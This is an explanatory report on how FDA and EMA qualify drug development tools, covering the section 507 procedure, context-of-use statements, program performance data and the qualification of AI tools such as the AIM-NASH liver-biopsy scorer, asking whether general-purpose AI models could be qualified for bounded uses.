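# Can general-purpose AI models be qualified for bounded uses, as drug development tools are?

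## What does it mean for a drug development tool to be qualified?

A drug development tool is a method, material or measure that helps a company develop a drug and helps a regulator review it. Examples include blood tests, symptom questionnaires, animal models of disease and computer models. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can declare a tool "qualified", which means that drug companies and reviewers can rely on it for one specific purpose, in circumstances that FDA describes in writing. Any company may then use the tool for that purpose without having to justify it again. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs a similar procedure. Congress wrote the American procedure into law in 2016, years before the current AI models existed. If a regulator qualified one of these models, the status would cover one specific use, though the model can read medical records, grade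 scans and draft trial documents, among thousands of other things.

### Why drug companies need measures that regulators accept

A company that wants to sell a new drug (the sponsor) first tests it in the laboratory and in animals for signs that it works and signs of harm. It then files an investigational new drug application so that it can test the drug in people. Phase 1 trials look mainly for a safe dose in a small group. Phase 2 trials look for early evidence of benefit in patients. Phase 3 trials, often with hundreds or thousands of patients, compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. If the results are good, the sponsor files a new drug application (or a biologics license application, for products such as vaccines and antibodies). The FDA review division responsible for that disease then judges whether the application contains "substantial evidence" that the drug works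 and whether the benefits justify the risks.

The result of a drug trial depends heavily on whom the sponsor enrolls and what it measures. In autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease, for example, an inherited condition in which cysts slowly enlarge the kidneys, many patients will lose little kidney function during the few years of a trial, with or without treatment. A trial made up mostly of these patients could miss the effect of a good drug. The sponsor would therefore like to enroll people who are about to get worse, and it needs a way of finding them that FDA will accept.

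Osteoporosis trials have the same problem with measuring outcomes. Patients care about broken bones, but trials that count fractures have to be large and can take two to five years, according to FDA (2025). In December 2025 the agency therefore qualified a substitute measure, the percentage change in bone mineral density at the hip after 24 months. Trials that use it still take two years, but they can probably be smaller, which is likely the main gain, because bone density changes in nearly every participant and only a few will break a bone.

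FDA recognizes three routes by which a measure like this can gain acceptance, according to its *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs*. A sponsor can justify the measure in its own drug application, the measure can already be accepted in clinical practice, or someone can have it qualified. A sponsor that takes the first route may have to justify the measure again for its next drug, and its competitors may have to do the same for theirs.

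### Four kinds of tool

A **biomarker** is an objectively measurable characteristic, such as blood pressure, that indicates a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment. A **clinical outcome assessment** measures a patient's symptoms, mental state or daily functioning, none of which count as biomarkers. Examples include a timed walk and a diary in which people with asthma score their breathlessness every evening.

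An **animal model**, in FDA's sense, is a particular species exposed to a particular agent by a particular route, producing a disease that resembles the human one. Rabbits that inhale anthrax spores would be an example. FDA qualifies animal models only for drugs that it can approve on animal evidence of effectiveness because human trials would be unethical or impractical. Models for routine safety testing are not eligible.

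A **computational model** calculates or predicts something from data. For example, one might use results in adults to estimate how much of a drug will reach a child's bloodstream. US law doesn't list these models separately but covers them under a catch-all for "any other method, material, or measure" that FDA finds useful. FDA's *Innovative Science and Technology Approaches for New Drugs (ISTAND) Program* describes a fourth program, which the agency set up for tools that fit none of the three older ones. FDA lists AI-based algorithms that evaluate patients, develop new endpoints or inform study design among the submissions it might consider. FDA counted 20 qualified tools and 151 projects in development across all its qualification programs on January 1, 2026.

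### From letter to decision

The qualification procedure is in section 507 of the main US law on drugs, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress added the section in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. PolicyRisk's *Qualification of Drug Development Tools* reproduces the text. FDA had already run a voluntary program for some years, and Congress gave it a legal basis, fixed stages, and publication requirements. FDA's *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020), a guidance for industry and FDA staff, gives the practical details.

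The party that seeks qualification is called the requestor. It can be one drug company, but the work often costs more than a single organization can afford, and FDA encourages consortia.

The requestor begins with a short letter of intent that describes the tool, the gap in drug development that it would fill, the scientific reasoning, and the proposed context of use, meaning the circumstances and purpose for which people would rely on the tool. FDA accepts or declines the letter. A requestor whose letter is declined can revise it and try again.

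If FDA accepts, the requestor submits a qualification plan. The plan covers the existing data, the gaps in them, and how the requestor will collect and analyze the rest. FDA replies with specific requests for data so that, before the expensive studies begin, both sides know what the final submission should contain.

The final submission, the full qualification package, contains the study protocols and reports, the analysis plans, the program files for the main statistical analyses and, unless FDA agrees to accept summaries, the data on individual subjects. A committee of scientists and senior medical officers from FDA's centers for drugs and biologics then decides whether to qualify the tool. The same committee rules on the letter and the plan. It can qualify the tool for a different context of use from the one the requestor proposed, if the data support it.

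FDA aims to review the letter in 3 months, the plan in 6 and the package in 10. These periods begin only once the agency has found a submission complete, and it gives no timetable for that check. FDA received one package, for a liver biomarker, on December 2, 2023 and issued its decision on November 12, 2025, about 23 months later. The guidance explains the steps, but FDA states that it does not cover evidentiary standards or performance criteria, so a requestor cannot learn from it how good a tool has to be.

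Section 507 also makes the process unusually public. At least twice a year, FDA must update a website with the stage each submission has reached, the submissions themselves (including their data and evidence), its written decisions, summaries of its reviews, any withdrawals, and a full list of qualified tools. The statute protects confidential commercial information in a drug application but has no equivalent general protection for what a requestor submits about a tool, apart from an exception for national security. FDA states in its guidance that it will not release trade secrets in response to freedom-of-information requests for material it has not posted. Disclosure is seldom a great worry for a blood marker, but it might be for a company whose tool is a commercial AI model.

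### What the status changes

Once FDA has qualified a tool, "any person" may use it within its context of use to support a drug's approval or its testing in people. The requestor gets no exclusive right from qualification, even if it paid for all the studies. A competitor can use the tool in its own application, and the review division will generally not reconsider whether the tool is suitable.

Congress also made explicit that nothing in section 507 alters the standard of evidence for approving a drug. A sponsor that uses hip bone density in place of fractures still has to run adequate, well-controlled trials and show that its drug raises bone density enough, but it no longer has to persuade FDA that bone density predicts fractures.

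Qualification is also voluntary. According to FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) qualification process*, a sponsor can use an unqualified tool if the reviewers of its application find it appropriate. That agreement does not make the tool qualified, and other sponsors cannot rely on it. FDA can rescind or modify a qualification if new information undermines it.

### One context of use, phrase by phrase

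The liver biomarker with the 23-month review is glutamate dehydrogenase, or GLDH. To detect liver injury from a drug, trial doctors watch for a rise in transaminases, enzymes that damaged liver cells release into the blood. Damaged muscle releases them too, so a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, whose muscles are breaking down, can have high levels without any liver injury. FDA explained when it announced the decision that this can confound the signal of a liver injury. GLDH is plentiful in the liver and scarce in muscle, so it helps distinguish liver injury from muscle damage.

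The requestor was the Critical Path Institute, a nonprofit organization in Arizona. FDA set out the context of use in three sentences of its letter, FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), and nearly every phrase narrows it:

- **"a safety biomarker"**. FDA sorts biomarkers into seven categories, and safety is the one for detecting harm. A sponsor cannot cite this decision to show that its drug works.
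- **"to be used in clinical trials"**. This leaves out animal studies and ordinary medical care.
- **"participants with elevated serum transaminases due to muscle injury or degeneration"**. This is the population. In its public announcement FDA was looser and put the word "particularly" before this group, but the letter has no such word, and the letter is the formal determination.
- **"when Drug Induced Liver Injury is being considered"**. This is the occasion. Somebody must already be asking whether the drug has hurt the liver.
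- **"in conjunction with standard hepatic injury monitoring biomarkers"**. FDA lists five of these, including the transaminases. GLDH adds to them and replaces none.
- **"has not been studied in patients with pre-existing liver disease"**. Here the data stop. FDA does not forbid the use, but a sponsor who wants it must bring its own evidence.

FDA did not name a laboratory kit because it qualifies the biomarker, not the method of measuring it, as its *About Biomarkers and Qualification* explains. A sponsor can use a different assay after showing the review division that it performs about as well as the one used to produce the original data.

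FDA's instructions to requestors, *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI) Outline of suggested Content Elements* (2026), now reprint the GLDH wording as an example. They limit each submission to one context of use, stated in at most 500 characters, and offer a template with blanks for the category of biomarker, the action or purpose, the target population and the type of study. FDA also asks for a decision tree with any cut-off values. The deficiencies in a companion list, FDA's *Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026), include statements that try to cover several patient populations or diseases, uses that help a doctor treat a patient, and uses that serve only a company's internal decisions.

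Some contexts of use don't fit in a short statement. In FDA's *Context of Use Transcript*, agency scientist Shashi Amur divides a well-made context of use into a concise use statement and a fuller set of conditions. The example is total kidney volume, the marker that solves the enrollment problem in polycystic kidney disease. It is used to identify patients at high risk of losing 30% of their kidney function, and the conditions include a minimum age of 12 and a validated, standardized protocol for taking and analyzing the images.

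Amur also explains why requestors accept such narrow uses. The context of use determines how much evidence FDA will want, so a requestor with modest data can first ask for a limited use, then request a broader one after sponsors have used the tool and produced more results.

### Neither drug approval nor device clearance

Qualification settles in advance one question that would otherwise come up in many separate drug reviews. Unlike drug approval, it does not allow a company to sell a product.

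People also confuse qualification with the clearance of medical devices. A scanner or a commercial blood test is a device, and a different FDA center authorizes devices for sale under a different part of the law. When FDA issued *Qualification of Biomarker Total Kidney Volume*, it noted that the decision did not change the status or labeling of any imaging device. Likewise, clearing a test for a molecule does not make that molecule a qualified biomarker. The device center has its own scheme, outside section 507, to qualify tools for developing devices.

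### The European version

EMA has no counterpart to section 507. It issues "qualification opinions" under its general power to give scientific advice, and it charges fees for them (EMA, *Qualification of novel methodologies (QoNM) for medicinal product development*, 2026). An applicant can request either a public opinion or a confidential letter advising on how to gather evidence. EMA publishes a favorable draft opinion for six weeks of comment and aims to adopt the final text around day 220. In spring 2026, it consulted on virtual control groups, which use records from earlier animal studies in place of some live control animals (PharmTech, 2026). The agencies differ most in how they handle unsuccessful requests. FDA posts its refusals, whereas EMA turns the request into confidential advice and publishes only a brief description. EMA's range is wider and includes patient registries, methods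 of data analysis (AI among them) and work done after a drug is on sale. If the method uses AI, EMA suggests that the context of use specify whether it will run on its own or assist a human. A proprietary method is eligible only if other developers will have access to it. An opinion does not confer the CE mark that devices need for sale in Europe. Both agencies have qualified total kidney volume (for EMA, see *Total Kidney Volume (TKV) as a prognostic biomarker*, 2015), but they have no formal joint procedure.

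### A model with no single use

A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is an AI model that developers train on broad data and that people can use for many different tasks. The European Union's AI Act defines the term similarly, by the model's generality and the range of distinct tasks it can perform competently. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train such a model on large amounts of text, and often images, largely by having it predict what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. The model uses the same set of parameters for every task, and what it does depends on what the user types. Older medical AI models were each trained for one task, such as outlining kidneys on scans.

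The four blanks in FDA's template have obvious answers for GLDH, but for a general-purpose model they have none until somebody picks a task. Picking one is not hard, and "Read clinic notes and flag patients who may meet the entry criteria of a kidney trial, for a coordinator to check" is a reasonable start on a context of use. But the same model would also draft the consent form, summarize the side effects and advise the coordinator on her own blood pressure, all in the same window. Excessive breadth is the first fault FDA lists in a context of use, and breadth is what makes a model general-purpose. Qualification attaches to a use, and the model has no single use, so it is far from clear what a requestor should write where the Critical Path Institute wrote "GLDH".

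## How well have the qualification programs worked?

FDA opened its biomarker program in 2007. By July 31, 2026, the agency had qualified 22 drug development tools: 11 biomarkers, 10 clinical outcome assessments and one animal model. Its twice-yearly update, reported in *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Deo, 2026), also listed 160 projects in development, 141 of which had got no further than an accepted letter of intent. FDA had not yet qualified any of the 27 projects in ISTAND, its program for new kinds of tool.

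### Before and after the 2016 law

| | Before December 13, 2016 | From then to the end of 2024 | January 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Clinical outcome assessments | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The middle column makes the law look more effective than it was, because all seven of those tools had entered under the older, informal procedure. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, found this for every biomarker that FDA had qualified by July 2025. *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the drug company Genentech, found the same for every outcome assessment qualified by October 2024. So for eight years FDA qualified no biomarker or outcome assessment that had begun under the procedure Congress wrote.

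The sources differ slightly on the dates. Collins and colleagues count seven of the first eight biomarkers as qualified before the law, but FDA's *21st Century Cures Act Report Regarding the Qualification Process under Section 507* lists two qualified after it, a malaria marker and a panel of kidney markers, which leaves six before it.

According to the same report, requestors sent FDA 118 letters of intent in the law's first five years, and FDA accepted 63. FDA received 51 qualification plans and only 7 full packages. Some projects that look stuck are probably still active, since a project stays at the letter stage until FDA accepts its plan. But interest in outcome assessments also seems to have dropped. In *Update on FDA’s COA Qualification Program*, Reasner, Sekar and Bent (2026) count 22 letters of intent in 2020 and between 5 and 13 in each year since.

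### Months and years

| Stage | FDA's target | Biomarkers, median (Collins and colleagues) | Outcome assessments, average (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | 3 months | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| Qualification plan | 6 months | 14 months | 8.4 months |
| Full package | 10 months | no dates published | 12.5 months |

The biomarker program looks much slower here, but part of the gap comes from how the two groups measured time. Collins and colleagues counted from the day the requestor submitted, whereas FDA counts only from when it finds a submission complete. Yang and colleagues timed that check separately, and it took an average of 27 days for a letter and 76 days for a plan. With that time added, a plan for an outcome assessment took about 11 months. The samples are also small (13 biomarker plans, and 10 plans and 5 full packages for outcome assessments), and review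 times vary widely, from 2 months for one plan to 23 for another.

Reviews of biomarker letters got slower after FDA published its targets in November 2020. The median review took 5.1 months for the 31 letters before that date and 13.4 months for the 12 after it.

Requestors' work on their qualification plans added more to the delay than FDA's reviews did. After FDA accepted a letter, requestors took a median of 32 months to produce a plan, or 47 months if the biomarker was a surrogate endpoint, meaning a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Qualifying an outcome assessment took about six years from start to finish.

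### Kidney markers and a lung diary

In 2008 FDA and EMA accepted a set of urine markers of kidney damage for use in animal studies, based on data that drug companies had pooled through the Critical Path Institute. In 2018 FDA qualified a panel of urine markers for people, but only to help detect injury to the kidney's tubules in phase 1 trials with healthy volunteers. In May 2026 the agency started a "biomarker incubator", whose pilot project concerns the same kind of marker. According to AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities*, FDA is asking sponsors for patient-level data on six such markers, including results that companies generated but never submitted, and for accounts of the trouble they had using them.

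The advice to start with a narrow use and widen it later depends on someone collecting the results. Eight years after the kidney panel qualified, FDA and the Critical Path Institute were still compiling them.

EXACT, the lung diary, is a questionnaire in which people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) record their symptoms so that trials can measure flare-ups. FDA qualified it in January 2014. Yang and colleagues found it in FDA's reviews of three COPD drugs, as an exploratory endpoint in 2017 and 2019 and as a secondary endpoint in 2020. The primary endpoint determines whether a trial succeeded, secondary endpoints can support further claims, and exploratory endpoints mostly generate ideas for later trials.

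The sponsor of the 2019 drug had asked to use the symptom questionnaire as a secondary endpoint. FDA replied that it would be better as an exploratory endpoint, because symptom questionnaires were in general "not reliable for studies of patient populations with moderate to severe disease". The labels of all three drugs instead cite the St. George's Respiratory Questionnaire, which FDA has never qualified.

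### Did sponsors use the tools?

The qualification program for outcome assessments has had limited success. Yang and colleagues searched FDA's published drug reviews for the seven assessments that had qualified by October 2024. Three appeared in the reviews of 11 drugs, never as a primary endpoint. The other four, which cover depression, asthma, lung cancer and irritable bowel syndrome, did not appear.

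Qualification can have helped with at most seven of those 11 drugs. Eight of the 11 used the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire (KCCQ), which asks people with heart failure about their symptoms and daily limitations. The KCCQ dates from 2000, and by the paper's chronology, four of the eight drugs had used it before FDA qualified it in April 2020. It is also the only one of the seven qualified instruments to appear on a drug's label.

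FDA's letters qualified all seven assessments for "exploratory use" and said that they needed more development work, so the review divisions were not ignoring the qualification decisions. A sponsor that wanted to base a claim on one of the assessments still had to make most of the case itself.

FDA's device center, by contrast, qualified the same questionnaire, the KCCQ, for use as a primary or secondary endpoint under its own Medical Device Development Tools program. Because both decisions concern the same instrument, the difference is more likely to come from how each center writes its decisions than from the evidence. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) presents the device center's wording as a model for the drug centers.

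Less public information is available about how qualified biomarkers are used. In the same white paper, Friends of Cancer Research asks FDA to publish more examples of how sponsors and reviewers use them.

### Models on a separate list

Computer models and statistical methods have mostly taken another route. In June 2013, FDA found a simulator of Alzheimer's disease trials "fit for purpose", the first tool to receive that status, according to Drug Discovery News' *A landmark for AD*. A consortium run by the Critical Path Institute had built it. Sponsors planning a trial can use it to estimate how changes such as adding patients or extending follow-up would affect the results. It accounts for how the disease usually progresses, how people respond to a placebo and how many drop out. EMA judged the simulator "suitable for use". Pink Sheet's *FDA Adapts Drug Development Tool Procedures to Adopt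 Alzheimer’s Simulation Tool* (2014) suggested that FDA's way of accepting the simulator might matter as much as the simulator itself.

FDA's *Drug Development Tools* page lists three more, all of them methods for choosing a dose:

- **MCP-Mod** (Janssen and Novartis, May 2016). The sponsor names in advance several shapes that the curve relating dose to response might take. It tests whether the trial data support any of them, with a correction for running several tests, and then uses a well-fitting curve to estimate the dose for phase 3.
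- **Bayesian Optimal Interval design, or BOIN** (Ying Yuan of MD Anderson Cancer Center, December 2021). This is a rule for phase 1 trials, mostly in cancer. The sponsor sets a tolerable rate of serious side effects, for example 30%. With the usual settings, the next patients get a higher dose if the observed rate at the current dose is below about 24%, a lower dose if it is above about 36%, and the same dose otherwise. If one of the first three patients has a serious side effect, the rate is 33% and the dose stays where it is.
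- **Empirically based Bayesian Emax models** (Pfizer, August 2022). The response at dose *D* follows the curve E0 + Emax × *D* / (ED50 + *D*), where E0 is the response on placebo, Emax the largest effect the drug can have, and ED50 the dose that gives half of it. The method starts from expectations about these numbers drawn from earlier dose-finding studies, so that a small trial does not produce a wild estimate.

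FDA attributes the separate list to the "evolving nature" of such tools and its "inability to provide formal qualification" for them. It evaluates each tool and publishes its finding to encourage others to use the tool. Because the finding falls outside section 507, the law does not guarantee that any person may rely on the tool.

The explanation suits the Alzheimer's simulator. A model fitted to past trials should be refitted when new results come in, so a decision about the 2013 version would apply to a model that careful sponsors had stopped using. The explanation suits BOIN much less well, because BOIN is a published rule that gives the same answer every time. It may matter more that FDA lists the disease area for all three dosing methods as "Multiple". A method that works for any drug in many diseases fits FDA's one-population template badly, and so would a general-purpose model.

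The list has four entries, the latest from August 2022. It does not include the trial simulators for Parkinson's disease and Duchenne muscular dystrophy that FDA has since worked on with the Critical Path Institute.

### The European count

EMA qualified nine biomarkers from 2008 to 2020, according to the study *Biomarkers in Medicines Development*. FDA had qualified eight by the end of that period. The two agencies work under quite different rules, so the similar totals are some evidence that qualification is difficult more because of the biomarkers and the data than because of American procedure.

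European developers also drop out early. Of 41 first meetings about biomarkers with EMA's innovation staff, 12 led to a request for scientific advice or qualification. Suggested reasons are that many projects were immature or that EMA's fees put developers off.

### Who pays, and who benefits

One cause of the low output is a free-rider problem. Competitors can use a qualified tool, so each company does better by waiting for another to pay for the studies. A company can also validate the measure inside its own drug application, keep the data confidential and get an answer on its own schedule. AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers* reports that Lowell Zeta, an FDA deputy commissioner, acknowledged in February 2026 that larger companies often do this.

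The figures on who applies fit this account. Private companies submitted only 13 of the 86 outcome assessments that Yang and colleagues counted, while public-private partnerships submitted 37 and academics 36.

As a remedy, early drafts of the 2016 law included a second, proprietary pathway, which industry wanted and FDA opposed because the agency lacked the resources. John Stone, who worked on the bill as a House staffer, told the February meeting that the excitement "went away a little bit" once that pathway was dropped, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*.

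FDA's *Clinical Outcome Assessment (COA) Qualification Program* page states that the owner of a qualified assessment keeps its copyright and may charge a reasonable fee. That may be enough reward for the developer of a questionnaire. But according to Tala Fakhouri, who used to lead data science and AI policy at FDA's drug center, small technology companies and universities don't want to publish how their software tools work, because the tools are what they sell.

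Free riding cannot be the whole explanation, however, because it would lead few people to apply, and 118 did in the first five years. Most of the losses came after the letter of intent, which suggests that FDA's resources and the evidence also played a part.

Companies pay fees when they submit drug applications, and those fees come with deadlines for FDA's reviewers. Qualification brings in no fees, and the law sets no deadlines for it. At a December 2025 meeting, FDA representatives said that projects are delayed when staff shortages make experts from other divisions unavailable. Michael Montalto, who took a liver-biopsy tool through qualification at PathAI, described "long gaps in time" between the stages. The process took five years, and Montalto added that developers have no assurance of a market at the end because the technology changes so fast.

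One complaint about the qualification programs is that FDA asks for too much evidence. FDA has a fair answer, since a bad surrogate endpoint in one application misleads reviewers about one drug, while a bad qualified one could mislead them about every drug in the class. The low number of qualifications may therefore partly reflect proper caution. The other complaint, that requestors can't tell how much evidence FDA will ask for, is harder to answer. Lavezzari and Womack (2015), in *Industry perspectives on biomarker qualification*, surveyed companies before the law passed and found that early agreement on a standard of evidence was one of their greatest needs.

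Friends of Cancer Research adds that sponsors doubt whether review divisions will accept a qualified biomarker without asking for the evidence again. If the sponsors are right, qualification saves them little. The record of the outcome assessments gives them some reason for doubt.

### What FDA has changed

In February 2026 FDA revised its outline for biomarker letters of intent, *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* (2026). Besides following the rules on the context of use, requestors must now give a timeline for the qualification plan and the full qualification package. The timeline must include expected completion dates and anything outside the requestors' control that could cause delays, such as waiting for another group's dataset. Requestors must also compare the biomarker with those already in use. FDA also updated the procedure for meeting its staff before submitting a letter.

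These changes should reduce the number of weak letters and of projects that sit for years without a plan. They do less to resolve the uncertainty over evidence. For instance, FDA asks for the sensitivity, specificity and precision of the measurement but sets no minimum for any of them. An outline also can't fund reviewers or stop competitors from waiting.

Even so, the pace has picked up. FDA qualified no biomarkers between 2018 and November 2025, then qualified three in two months, including hip bone density, its first qualified surrogate endpoint. In the 12 months to July 2026, it qualified five tools in total. Reasner and colleagues report that the average time ISTAND took to decide on a letter fell by more than half in 2025. All of this is recent, and the three biomarkers came from projects that had been under way for years, so they are weak evidence about the revised process.

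The qualification programs may get money from the next user-fee program, which would start when the current one expires in September 2027. In January 2026, FDA and the drug industry agreed on draft language about drug development tools for the next program, but the published minutes don't give the terms of that language.

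## Which AI tools have regulators qualified so far?

FDA and EMA have both qualified AIM-NASH, a program that scores liver biopsies, and each described it as the first AI tool it had qualified. In 2022, EMA had already accepted PROCOVA, a statistical procedure that can use an AI forecast of each patient's outcome. FDA has also admitted two AI tools to its ISTAND program, one that rates depression and anxiety and one that predicts liver damage, but it had not qualified either by the end of July 2026.

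### A disease that pathologists score differently

In metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly called NASH), fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Trials of MASH drugs usually rely on biopsies to decide who can enroll and to see whether the drug worked. A pathologist examines stained slices of liver and grades fat and inflammation from 0 to 3 and ballooning, the swelling of injured liver cells, from 0 to 2. The pathologist separately stages scarring, or fibrosis, from 0 to 4, where 4 means cirrhosis.

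Pathologists often disagree about these scores. In the studies that EMA reviewed, two pathologists reading the same slide gave the same fibrosis stage 62% of the time and the same inflammation grade 45% of the time. This disagreement matters because many trials count a patient as a responder if fibrosis improves by a single stage. Sponsors therefore often have three pathologists read each biopsy.

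PathAI, a company in Boston, built AIM-NASH, since renamed AIM-MASH AI Assist, to let one pathologist do the work of that panel. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how it works. One set of neural networks, trained on 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists, labels each pixel of a scanned slide, for example as fat or scar tissue. A second set, trained on the scores of 10 specialists, converts the labeled regions into the four scores. During training, the second set also estimated how harshly or leniently each specialist graded, so that the finished tool could leave out those biases.

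### How PathAI tested it

Nobody knows the "true" score of a biopsy, so PathAI used a consensus of experts. Two liver pathologists scored each case and a third broke ties. PathAI then measured agreement with that consensus by weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average gap between the two sets of scores) / (average gap expected by chance)

If two readers differ by 0.3 of a grade on average, and would differ by 0.9 by chance alone, kappa is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Kappa is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance.

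The main study used 1,501 biopsies from trials of three drugs. At least three pathologists from a group of eight read each biopsy without help, and one from a separate group of six read it with AIM-NASH. To pass, agreement with the consensus could be at most 0.1 lower on the kappa scale for the assisted readings than for the unaided ones, after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

| Feature | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | Pathologist alone | Difference |
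|---|---|---|---|
| Fat (steatosis) | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 |

AIM-NASH passed on all four features. It clearly improved readings of inflammation and ballooning, which pathologists find hardest, and made almost no difference for fat and fibrosis. FDA (2025) summarized the evidence cautiously, saying that assisted readings were about as close to the expert consensus as individual pathologists' readings were.

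EMA asked whether this was the right comparison, since AIM-NASH would replace a panel and not a lone pathologist. PathAI responded with an extra analysis comparing the assisted readings with a second panel's. AIM-NASH did slightly worse than the panel, but within the margin. EMA also noticed that earlier studies had reported kappas of 0.75 to 0.84 for fibrosis among specialists, compared with 0.65 here. It accepted that those studies used different biopsies and methods, but wrote that some questions about clinical meaning remained.

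The strongest argument for the tool is its consistency. PathAI ran the algorithm without a pathologist on about 150 cases, scanning the same slides on three different days, and the scores matched 93% to 96% of the time. When three laboratories scanned the slides, the scores matched 85% to 91% of the time. PathAI had aimed to show a rate above 85%, and across laboratories it did so only for ballooning. Still, the tool's scores matched each other much more often than different pathologists' scores did. When PathAI ran the algorithm five times on the same digital image, the scores were identical, so the remaining variation comes from preparing and scanning the slides.

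The evidence is weakest for mild disease. Fewer than 1% of the biopsies in the main study had no fibrosis, because MASH trials rarely enroll such patients. The assisted readings did not meet the 0.1 margin for separating stages 0 and 1 from the rest. They were better than unaided readings at recognizing stages 2 and 3 (by 9.3 percentage points) but worse at ruling them out (by 8.6 points). Many MASH trials recruit patients at these stages, so a trial that uses AIM-NASH will probably admit some patients whom an expert panel would have excluded.

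### The exact context of use

EMA's committee for human medicines adopted its opinion on AIM-NASH on February 27, 2025, about 20 months after PathAI applied. The EMA context of use covers phase 2 and phase 3 trials in MASH, where sponsors can use the tool to help decide who enrolls and to measure primary or secondary outcomes that depend on biopsies. The tool is "an aid to a single central pathologist", and the slides must come from the Aperio AT2 scanner. The context of use does not include determining whether a patient has progressed to cirrhosis, which some trials count as a final outcome, because PathAI had not designed its studies to test that.

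FDA announced its own decision on December 8, 2025. PathAI had first proposed a broader use to the agency, and the title of the letter of intent posted by FDA describes the model as a "Histologic-based Surrogate Endpoint". FDA qualified a use closer to the European version. According to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, it covers enrollment and the biopsy endpoints that support accelerated approval, meaning approval based on an early measure reasonably likely to predict a real benefit.

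Any drug program can now use the tool for its qualified purpose, Reuters reported. Doctors cannot use it to diagnose their own patients because the FDA has not cleared it for use outside trials, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA qualifies 1st AI drug development tool for reading MASH images*.

FDA handled AIM-NASH through its biomarker program. Its decision covers a single company's software, which runs on that company's platform, whereas the GLDH decision left the choice of laboratory test open.

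### What the pathologist has to do

Both regulators require a pathologist to review the slide. In the European version, the pathologist checks that the sample is good enough to score, looks for signs of other diseases, and then accepts or rejects each of the four scores. FDA holds pathologists "fully responsible for final interpretation".

In practice the pathologist has less room to disagree with the tool than this suggests. Under the workflow that EMA accepted, a pathologist whose score is within one point of the tool's accepts the tool's score and signs off the case. If the gap is two points or more, a second pathologist reviews the slide, and if the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score stands. The ballooning scale only runs from 0 to 2, so a pathologist can reject the tool's ballooning score only when one score is 0 and the other is 2. A pathologist who differs from the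 tool by one fibrosis stage also accepts its score, even though a one-stage change can decide whether a patient counts as a responder.

PathAI justifies the rule by arguing that letting pathologists adjust every score would bring back the inconsistency the tool is meant to remove. This is reasonable, but the human check then has little effect on the scores. Pathologists in the main study differed from the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%. For fibrosis, kappa was 0.636 for the algorithm alone and 0.653 with a pathologist. For the other three features, adding a pathologist changed kappa by 0.003 or less.

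The pathologist can still catch a blurred scan or a second liver disease, neither of which kappa measures. But the accuracy in these studies comes almost entirely from the algorithm, so regulators can't rely much on the human reviewer to correct its scores. EMA advised sponsors to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use the tool's scores for rejected slides instead of the human readings.

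### Old trials, new scores

PathAI also gave EMA the results of using the algorithm alone to rescore biopsies from finished trials. In a phase 2 trial of pegbelfermin, the benefit was statistically significant with AIM-NASH but not with the original readings. In a trial of semaglutide, AIM-NASH scores showed a clearer relationship between dose and response, but smaller effects at the lower doses. In the phase 3 trial of resmetirom, response rates fell slightly in both the drug and placebo groups, and the conclusion stayed the same. EMA found these results reassuring because the changes went in both directions.

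PathAI has since publicized results from the phase 2 WAYFIND trial, which tested a combination of semaglutide and two other drugs in patients with MASH cirrhosis. The trial missed its fibrosis endpoint when pathologists scored the biopsies by hand and met it when they used AIM-NASH. PathAI writes that the tool could be "turning a failed primary endpoint into a successful one".

That could be right, since a less noisy measure can reveal an effect that noisy readings hid. But a measure that tended to overstate improvement would produce the same result, and choosing the measure after the trial has failed makes it hard to tell which has happened. Data on what later happened to the patients would help more. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, a paper by the tool's developers, reports that the tool's scores predicted how long patients with advanced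 fibrosis went without disease progression. However, those were continuous scores, which can fall between the usual grades, and EMA's context of use covers only the ordinary grades and stages.

### Retraining and new versions

PathAI locked the model before the validation studies, so its parameters no longer change. EMA qualified only this locked version. It encouraged PathAI to keep improving the tool but warned that major changes, such as adding a lot of new training data, might require a new qualification.

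Small changes are harder to handle because EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification opinion. A drug company that used AIM-NASH in its trials must document every change to the tool, including minor ones, in its application to sell the drug. PathAI decides whether a change is major or minor. By the time of the opinion, it had made three updates since the validated version. It classed them as low-risk, and EMA agreed. But EMA worried that small changes could add up, and that the tool could become less accurate over time even if nobody changed it, for example because laboratories had changed their equipment. It suggested that PathAI set a performance threshold below which it would retrain the model. It also admitted that regulators had no established framework for managing these problems.

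FDA did not mention retraining or new versions in its announcement.

### PROCOVA: a procedure that accepts many models

AIM-NASH measures something that determines whether a drug looks effective. PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment), the procedure that EMA accepted in September 2022, is a much safer use of AI. It comes from the American company Unlearn.AI and is meant to make trials smaller or more precise.

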